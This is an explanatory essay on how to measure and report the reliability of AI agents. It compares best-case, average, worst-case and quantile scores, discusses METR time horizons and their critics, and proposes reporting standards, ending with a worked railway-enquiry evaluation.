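Someone misusing a model may need only one success, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds needs almost every refund to be right. If nobody checks the refunds before they go out, the company can't keep the good attempts and discard the bad ones. The best-case score is therefore of little use for unattended work, and the worst-case score is the natural choice.

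*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes one such failure, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. The customer bought a full-price ticket, and a Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay him damages. The wrong answer harmed him even if the chatbot answered many other customers correctly.

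A strict worst-case score falls towards zero as the number of attempts grows, so a company needs a more practical target. If it issues 200 refunds a day, a success rate of 99% means two mistakes a day, and 99.9% means one every five days. The company can also ask for a high quantile of reliability, such as the success rate the system reaches on at least 95% of task types. By this measure, the earlier system A, which solves every item 90% of the time, scores 90%, while system B, which always solves 90 items and never the other 10, scores zero. B is still the better choice for a company that knows which ten items fail and sends them to its staff.

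High reliability also takes a lot of testing to establish. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 successes in a row.

### Small error rates in long jobs

An agent doing a job with many steps has to get every step right, or notice and repair its mistakes. If it can't repair them and errors are independent, its chance of finishing the job is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

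| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes four or five mistakes from a 500-item test, which is easy to overlook on a chart of averages. In a 100-step job, the same improvement raises the completion rate from 37% to 90%.

Checking can have almost the same effect. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, a check catches nine out of ten failures, and the agent retries each caught failure once. About 0.11% of steps still fail, and the agent completes 90% of its 100-step jobs.

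### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and his co-authors at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve finding and combining information from websites and files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

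Each agent attempted every task five times, and a language model wrote five paraphrases of each request, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers also injected faults into 20% of tool calls, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. They calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
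| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Accuracy rose steadily over about two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when only the wording of the request changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

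The newest models in the study are at least six months old, and two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which they note may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

#### Outcome consistency

The metric closest to the gap between pass@k and pass^k is outcome consistency. For T tasks, where p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t, it is

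- C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs, one failure lowers a task's contribution from 1 to 0.36, and two failures lower it to 0.04. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

With few runs, the formula overestimates consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because five runs can never split evenly. System A has a true consistency of 0.64 but would average about 0.71. The low scores in the study are therefore, if anything, too high.

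#### Knowing when to ask for help

An unreliable agent is easier to use if its confidence ratings show which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and staff have time to check the 100 results with the lowest ratings. They catch every mistake if those are the 100 wrong results, but only about ten if the ratings are unrelated to the mistakes.

Newer models, especially Claude models, gave confidence ratings that were closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at rating their failures lower than their successes, and some of the latest were worse. A model that is right 80% of the time could report 80% confidence in every answer, which would match its success rate but wouldn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

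#### Why severity stays out of the average

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average hides rare disasters. If safety counted for a quarter of the total, an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks would lose only 0.0025 points out of 1. The researchers treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset.

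The study's safety score has a similar weakness, since it is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor one, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. A buyer who wants to avoid the first agent has to look at frequency and severity separately, and the study reports both.

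#### Two objections

The first objection is that reliability will come automatically as models improve, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues answer that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

The formula for outcome consistency partly supports both sides. At 70% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.16 to 1, so accuracy is a poor guide to it. At 99% accuracy, consistency must be at least 0.96. The objection therefore gets stronger as models improve, but an agent with 99% accuracy per step would still fail most 100-step jobs.

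The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not much use. The researchers agree, and suggest that users reweight or leave out the parts of the score that don't suit their purpose. That makes the overall score only one of many reasonable summaries, and someone who cares mainly about whether confidence ratings match accuracy would see more progress than the headline finding suggests.

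### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure makes the required success rate explicit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works.

METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length, or an expert's estimate if it has no reliable measurement. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success p to the length t in minutes:

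- p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

The fitted number a sets the overall level of success, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b), because 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
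|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 26 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h |

The first three rows use METR's original set of tasks, and the last uses a larger set from 2026. For Mythos Preview, the 50% figure is from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and the 80% figure is from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

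The ranking depends on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 67% longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's at 50% success, but shorter at 80%. Claude's curve is flatter (b is 0.40, compared with 0.58), so it succeeds more often on long tasks but fails more often on short ones.

If a model had a constant chance of failure per minute of task length, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In the table it is between a quarter and an eleventh, so long tasks are not just chains of equally risky steps. One reason the ratio is smaller is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its best-case score on these tasks was therefore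 about 67% and its worst-case score about 33%.

#### Is 80% enough?

Marcus objects that a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance", and wants to see results at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend.

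A rough calculation supports METR's caution. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about 35 seconds, while a curve with the same 50% horizon but a constant chance of failure per minute gives two minutes. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve, but both figures are far below the 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Even if the 50% and 99% horizons grew at similar rates, the 99% horizon would still be much shorter. If both double every four months, the 99% horizon would take roughly two to three years to reach the current 50% horizon, so a company that needs a 99% success rate would be that far behind the headline figure.

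#### Beyond the range of the tasks

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using when it added Mythos Preview in May 2026. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and few of its tasks were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

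The uncertainty was already large below that limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the estimated 50% horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%.

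Kinniment and colleagues published an update in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### People fail at long tasks too

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed success rate is the wrong standard for deciding when AI reaches human level, because the professionals METR hired also failed more often as tasks got longer. The paper instead proposes using the task length at which the model's success-rate curve crosses the human one as the horizon. The percentages below follow from the two fitted curves.

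| Length of task | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

By this measure, GPT-5's horizon is 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. The human-relative horizon had also been growing much faster than the 50% horizon, doubling every 1.9 months rather than every 6.8. On the fitted curve, people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks, so requiring a model to complete 50% of them to count as human-level would hold it to a far higher standard than the people in the data.

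METR plays down the human success rates mainly because the participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. A contractor who gives up after several hours may well have been able to do the job. The human-relative horizon is very sensitive to these success rates because it depends on where two nearly parallel curves cross. For Claude Opus 4.5, they crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the curves would cross at 36 minutes.

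The essay's author acknowledges that nobody should take the larger figure literally, and argues that better human data would delay by only months the date when models overtake people. One reader replied that the ratio between models' 50% and 80% horizons had shown no consistent trend, which makes it doubtful that the models' curves were steadily flattening towards the human one. The author answered that the trend was noisy but statistically significant among OpenAI's models.

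The objection is sound when the question is whether a model does as well as the person it would replace, but it doesn't show that the model is dependable. At the crossing point for GPT-5, people and the model both fail 64% of the time, so an employer who needs the work done correctly can't rely on either without a check. The author accepts that fixed success rates suit cases that call for an absolute standard.

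### When checking is cheap

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI therefore posted results for about 9% of the problems.

A 9% success rate would be far too low for an agent that issues refunds, but in mathematics it was a major result. The roughly 3,600 problems without a result used computing time but didn't make the other 372 results less valuable, because a correct proof is useful no matter how many other attempts failed.

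This works only if people can tell the good proofs from the bad ones. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. For these, a reader mainly has to confirm that the code states the right problem. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error.

Checking can easily cost more than the attempts. At a 9% success rate, each success takes about 11 attempts. If an attempt costs $10, the attempts cost about $110 per success. If a mathematician has to spend $500 worth of time checking each attempt, checking adds about $5,500 per success.

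OpenAI's researchers also use agents that often fail. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Yet when OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. An agent that fails about half the time can be very valuable to an expert who notices the failures and can try again.

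The average hides large differences between kinds of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A manager deciding which tasks to leave unattended needs the success rate for each kind.

### When checking takes an expert

Many jobs have no equivalent of a proof checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Graders judged the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

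The average and the pass rate therefore give very different impressions of the same work. A report that scores 82% may save an employee time as a draft, but Epoch could not publish it as is. Someone who knows the subject has to find what is missing, which may take nearly as long as writing the report.

Retrying also helps less here, because a person or model has to pick the best attempt. The models tended to accept their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people, so they are poor at choosing the best of ten drafts.

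METR's tasks are closer to the mathematics problems than to Epoch's reports, because a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. The tasks don't involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. They therefore mostly lack some of the conditions that make unattended work risky.

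Naam estimates that at 80% success, AI can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Projections from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap may come from how METR measures task length, since a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people it hires. Even a tenfold difference would leave the projections three or four times as long as Naam's estimates. The 16 minutes is not a direct measurement, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

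### Choosing the score

The right score depends on what an unnoticed failure costs, what checking costs, and whether the user can try again. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, an unnoticed failure costs F, checking a result costs C, and redoing a failed task costs R. If checks catch every failure, checking is worthwhile when

- C < (1 − p)(F − R)

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, each unnoticed failure costs $500, and redoing the work costs $20, then a check is worth up to $48. If the success rate rises to 99%, a check is worth at most $4.80. A company that pays $10 per check should then stop checking, which makes it more dependent on the agent's reliability as the agent improves.

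In this calculation only the average success rate matters, because the company can absorb individual losses and add them up. The average is not enough when one failure could ruin the company or injure someone, or when a single error spoils a long job.

| Use | Unnoticed failure | Checking | Retrying | Most useful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for proofs that a computer can check | Unlikely | Cheap | Easy | Best case (pass@k) |
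| Drafting code that a colleague reviews | Moderate cost | Moderate cost | Easy | Average |
| Issuing refunds unattended | Costly | Too expensive for every case | Often too late | Worst case (pass^k) or a high quantile |
| Changing a company's only copy of its records | Possibly ruinous | Often too late | Impossible | Worst case, with a separate limit on severe failures |

A company can sometimes move a task to a safer row without improving the model. If an agent edits a copy of the records and a person approves the changes, an accidental deletion wastes a few minutes instead of destroying the data. But the person has to check the changes. If they approve hundreds a day without reading them, the agent is effectively unattended.

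## How should an evaluation report its results?

A buyer or regulator can choose the right score only if the evaluator has published it and the set-up that produced it. Many papers leave out both. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of research published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields.

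One study compared the best model in each paper it reviewed with the strongest model available at the time of testing. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The median gap was 10.45 points, about half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150). In early 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, released in 2024.

About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. The full text often lacks the details a reader would look for there.

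| Detail | Share of full-text papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on (for models that can reason at length) | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools (for models that can use them) | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% |

Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that only 15.1% explained how they dealt with the randomness of a model's output. In the rest, a reader may be unable to tell whether a score comes from one run, the average of several or the best of several.

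### How a weak set-up becomes "AI can't do this"

Gringras and Salahshoor describe an invented but typical case. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on clinical diagnosis, without reasoning, tools or web search. The model does badly, and the abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper reports this as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and policy papers cite the claim. The researchers reported their result honestly, but the abstract's claim and the headline both omit the configuration they tested.

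Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. If each of nine settings reduces a system's remaining performance by 10%, the system keeps only 39% of its original performance (0.9^9). Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this by applying nine downgrades to Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a benchmark of real software bugs, which reduce it to 9.9%. The example is rough because only three of the downgrades are based on measurements from that benchmark, and each of those three also involves switching to an older model. The other six are estimates, and the calculation assumes that the effects are independent.

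The audit doesn't show how many published conclusions are wrong, because nobody reran the studies with better models or settings. It also doesn't support the idea that outdated models explain why some papers are pessimistic. Papers with negative conclusions tested models that were 0.29 points stronger than those in papers with positive conclusions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

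The size of the gap is also uncertain. Most papers did not say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if we assume no delay and falls to 3.83 if we assume a one-year delay. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Some gap was almost inevitable, since the comparison is with the best model available and many researchers have reasons to test a different one.

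A language model did most of the reading, and the full text was available for only a quarter of the papers. Two people checked a sample of its judgments about the abstracts. The share of general claims is 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose labels are used. This count treats a claim based on many leading models the same as one based on a single weak model.

### Which settings to disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test existing models.

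| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of the tests |
| Comparison | The model's place in its family and why the researchers chose it; whether the claim is about the best available AI, AI in ordinary use or this kind of model only; what they compared it with |
| Configuration | Reasoning on or off; reasoning effort; tools and retrieval; surrounding software; prompting strategy |
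| Results | Sampling settings and number of runs per item; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact version, the scope of the claim or, where relevant, the reasoning setting. Stating these takes about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification has a different rule, based on the version and test dates, and they have not yet reconciled the two.

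These details would prevent much of the confusion in the diagnosis example. Readers still would not know how much the results varied, because the checklist includes the number of runs but has no separate item for the spread of scores. Researchers could disclose every setting and still publish only the score from the best of twenty prompts.

### Matching the statistic to the purpose

Mizrahi and colleagues argued in 2024 that the choice of statistic should depend on who will use the result. They based this on about 6.5 million model answers, from 20 models and 39 tasks. If a(i) is a model's accuracy under wording i of the instruction, the maximum, average and combined scores described earlier have these formulas and intended users:

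| Metric | Formula | Intended user |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum performance (MaxP) | highest a(i) | A developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product |
| Average performance (AvgP) | mean of all a(i) | A laboratory presenting a new model |
| Saturation (Sat) | 1 − (MaxP − AvgP) | Used to calculate the combined score |
| Combined performance score (CPS) | Sat × MaxP | A company choosing a model for many tasks, such as a general chatbot |

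On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest best-case score across instruction wordings, 74%, but averaged 17% and 15%. Their combined scores are about 32% and 30%. A model that scored 50% under every wording would have a combined score of 50% and would be the better choice for a general chatbot. A developer who uses one fixed instruction would do better with Falcon or Vicuna.

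The models in that study are now obsolete, but relying on one prompt is still a problem. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. The published score, obtained with the default prompt, was near the bottom of the range across many prompts for some models and near the top for others. A shared prompt can therefore favour some models over others.

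*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of ten small language models, recommends reporting accuracy along with the spread across a fixed set of prompt variants. Larger models in the audit did not consistently have a smaller spread, so a buyer can't infer robustness from size.

#### Mean or maximum?

The most detailed guidance for dangerous capabilities is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts. It covers how developers report their tests, not whether the tests are good.

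STREAM lets evaluators choose the summary statistic, but a report gets full credit only if it justifies the choice. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour, and the maximum usually shows the most worrying output. STREAM also encourages evaluators to plot the results of all runs. For full credit, a report must also include a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, because a reader can't interpret a maximum without knowing how many runs it came from.

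Evaluators must also say whether they tried other conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, and give the results. This makes it harder to publish only the most convenient condition. Comparing conditions can mislead when two things change at once. In the standard's own example, a hypothetical model averages 52.6% with extra supporting software and 63.7% when it also gets more resources and five attempts, of which only the best counts. A reader can't tell how much of the 11-point rise came from the extra resources and how much from keeping the best attempt.

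STREAM also asks developers to state which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent. Doing so would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's biology evaluation. For comparisons with people, STREAM asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's.

### Estimating the whole distribution

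The maximum and the mean are poor measures of the accuracy users get when they write a bad prompt. A low quantile of accuracy across prompts is a better measure, but testing 100 prompts normally takes 100 times as much compute as testing one.

PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the accuracy under every prompt from a small fraction of the possible runs. Its simplest version uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. The probability that the system answers item j correctly under prompt i is

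- P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ is higher for prompts that work better and βⱼ is higher for harder items. The method has four steps:

1. Run a sample of prompt-item pairs, chosen so that each prompt and each item appears about equally often.
2. Find the values of θ and β that best fit the results.
3. For each prompt, combine the observed results with the formula's predictions for the items not tried.
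4. Put the prompts in order of estimated accuracy and read off the quantiles.

Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 items right with prompt A and 6 of 10 different items right with prompt B. If the model also did poorly on B's items with most other prompts, the fit attributes B's lower score to hard items rather than a bad prompt. In this way, results from the other prompts improve the estimate for B. More advanced versions also use the text of the prompts, so that results from one prompt improve the estimates for similar prompts.

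Averaging each prompt's few results would work much worse. With 1,600 runs spread over 100 prompts, each prompt gets 16 items. If the true accuracy is 70% under every prompt, the 5% and 95% quantiles of measured accuracy would still be nearly 40 points apart by chance.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles of scores across 100 prompts with about as many runs as it takes to test two prompts in full. Across three benchmarks, it needed as many runs as testing two to four prompts in full. Extreme quantiles generally needed more runs than the median.

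Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert in writing prompts could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5% quantile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get. These interpretations depend on the prompts in the pool. If all 100 prompts differ only in punctuation and layout, the 5% quantile is weak evidence of what inexperienced users would get, because they also leave out information and ask vague questions. Maia Polo and colleagues do not settle how to choose the pool.

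The formula also assumes that a better prompt is better for every item. The earlier wordings P and Q succeed on opposite halves of a test. PromptEval could correctly estimate 50% for each, but its quantiles would not show that the item-by-item worst case is 0%. An evaluator who needs that worst-case score has to run the same items under several wordings.

When a language model grades the answers, its prompt can also affect the results. Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 versions of its grading instructions, and 36% of the versions changed the ranking of the four models it graded. A report should therefore include the judge's prompt.

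### A worked report

In this invented example, a railway company is considering a model that answers travellers' questions. The company tests whether the model, given a timetable and a question in a traveller's own words, names the earliest connection that fits. Before the test, the company decides to use the model only if it gets more than 80% of the questions right under at least nine in ten wordings.

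The report first describes the test:

- **Configuration:** the exact model version and test dates, reasoning on at medium effort, no tools, default sampling settings.
- **Items:** 200 questions drawn at random from last year's enquiries, each with a timetable of about 30 trains.
- **Wordings:** 40 drawn at random from 1,000 that travellers had used. Two readers who had not seen any results first removed wordings that changed the question.
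- **Runs:** five for each item under each wording, or 40,000 attempts in all.
- **People:** 400 adults, paid a bonus for accuracy, each answering 20 items once. Together they answer every item once under every wording.

It then gives the results with the sentence that each one supports.

| Result | Model | People | What the company can say about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (95% interval) | 84% (80–88%) | 88% (86–90%) | It answers about 84% of such questions correctly. |
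| 10% quantile over wordings | 76% | 85% | With one wording in ten, accuracy is 76% or less. |
| 90% quantile over wordings | 90% | 91% | With about one wording in ten, accuracy is 90% or more. |
| Lowest and highest wording | 66% and 92% | 83% and 93% | These were the extremes among the 40 wordings tried. |
| Worst case, item by item | 31% | not measured | It solved 62 of the 200 items on all 200 attempts. |
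| Best case, item by item | 98% | not measured | It solved 196 items at least once in 200 attempts. |

The model fails the company's test because its 10% quantile is 76%. Reporting only the 84% average would have hidden this failure. If the company rewrote every question into one fixed wording before passing it to the model, the 90% quantile would be more relevant, but the company would have to confirm the chosen wording's performance on new items.

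#### Where the interval comes from

The 40,000 attempts are not 40,000 independent pieces of evidence about future questions, since they cover only 200 items and 40 wordings. If accuracy varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 22 points, and from wording to wording with one of 6 points, the margin of error is roughly

- 1.96 × √(22²/200 + 6²/40) = 3.6 points

Treating every attempt as independent would give a margin of 0.4 points, which is far too narrow. NIST, the US standards agency, points out in its *New Report* that common ways of reporting benchmark results can also mix up different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. In tests on 22 AI models, NIST used statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate each item's difficulty.

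#### Comparing the model with people

The averages for the model and for people are fairly close, and their intervals overlap. The difference is clearer at the 10% quantile, where people score nine points higher. The human score for each wording comes from 200 answers, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 85% to 91%, and there is little sign that the wording affects people at all. The model's score for each wording comes from 1,000 attempts and has a random error of only about one point, so chance does not explain its range of 66% to 92% across wordings.

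The table has no human figures for the item-by-item scores, because nobody answered the same item 200 times.

#### What the extremes add

The best-case score of 98% is almost no evidence of ability. Someone who picked one of 30 trains at random would have a 99.9% chance of getting a given item right at least once in 200 attempts. The four items the model never solved are more informative, because random guessing would almost certainly have solved them. The model may make the same mistake every time, or the answer key may be wrong, so the evaluator should check the key first.

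The worst-case score of 31% means that the model fails at least occasionally on most questions, so the company cannot list a few problem questions and send only those to its staff. The model may still be able to handle more than 31% of the questions.

### Objections

#### Cost

Testing 200 items once under one wording takes 200 attempts, while the full report took 40,000. For an agent that works for hours on each task, a test 200 times as large may be infeasible.

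But most of that cost comes from measuring the quantiles and extremes, not the average. If the company ran each of the 200 items only once, with the 40 wordings divided evenly among them, it could estimate the average over wordings with a margin of error of about 5 points instead of 3.6. This would cost no more than the usual test with one wording. Mizrahi and colleagues used a similar shortcut for OpenAI's models, choosing a random paraphrase for each item and repeating this 20 times.

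An evaluator with more money could use PromptEval to estimate the quantiles and save repeated runs for uses where consistency matters. Publishing the individual results takes little effort and lets readers calculate other scores.

#### The demand for one number

Buyers want to compare models quickly, and a table with six rows per model doesn't fit in a headline. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a single-number ranking is easy to act on, but says that knowing when and why models fail is often much more important.

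A single headline number is reasonable if it fits the intended use and is reported with the conditions under which it holds. The railway company could publish "at least 76% correct with about nine in ten travellers' wordings" rather than just "84% correct". A leaderboard can also rank models by one statistic, as long as it tests them all under the same conditions with the same number of attempts. The ranking becomes misleading when readers use it for a different purpose, such as choosing a model for unattended work from a table of maximum scores.

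#### Gaming

Carro and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A developer can manipulate each statistic in a different way. They can raise the maximum by trying more prompts, keep the minimum high by trying fewer, or raise the average by adding easy wordings.

Quantiles also depend on which wordings are tested. If the railway company added 40 near-copies of its best wordings, the 10% quantile would move from the fourth-lowest score to the eighth-lowest, even though the model had not changed.

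The combined score can also rise when a model's best result gets worse. A model that averages 20% with a maximum of 90% has a combined score of 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. If its maximum fell to 60% and its average stayed at 20%, the combined score would rise to 36%. With about 200 wordings, a developer could raise the combined score by making the model worse under its best wording, with almost no effect on the average.

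Fixing the wordings, number of runs and headline statistic before testing prevents most of these tricks. But developers can train their models on a fixed public set of wordings. An evaluator can instead publish how it samples wordings and draw new ones for each test, though scores from different tests then vary a little by chance.

#### Which variants count as equivalent?

A worst-case score is unfair if one of the wordings changes the question. "I need to be in Leeds by noon" and "I need to be in Leeds around noon" can have different right answers. Reasonable people may disagree about less obvious cases, and the choice of wordings then affects the result.

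Mizrahi and colleagues had people review paraphrases written by a language model, and the reviewers accepted 90% of them for one benchmark and 84% for another. Removing the rejected ones hardly changed how the models ranked by maximum, average or combined score, so they suggest that manual checking may be unnecessary. That conclusion doesn't extend to minimum scores, which they did not use. In the railway example, removing the lowest-scoring wording would raise the average by only half a point, but it would raise the minimum from 66% to the score of the next-lowest wording.

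As with altered test items, human results can help settle such disputes. If people score 87% under the wording that gave the model 66%, the low score counts against the model, but if people also drop to 66%, the wording is probably at fault. The evaluator can report scores with and without any wordings that remain in dispute.
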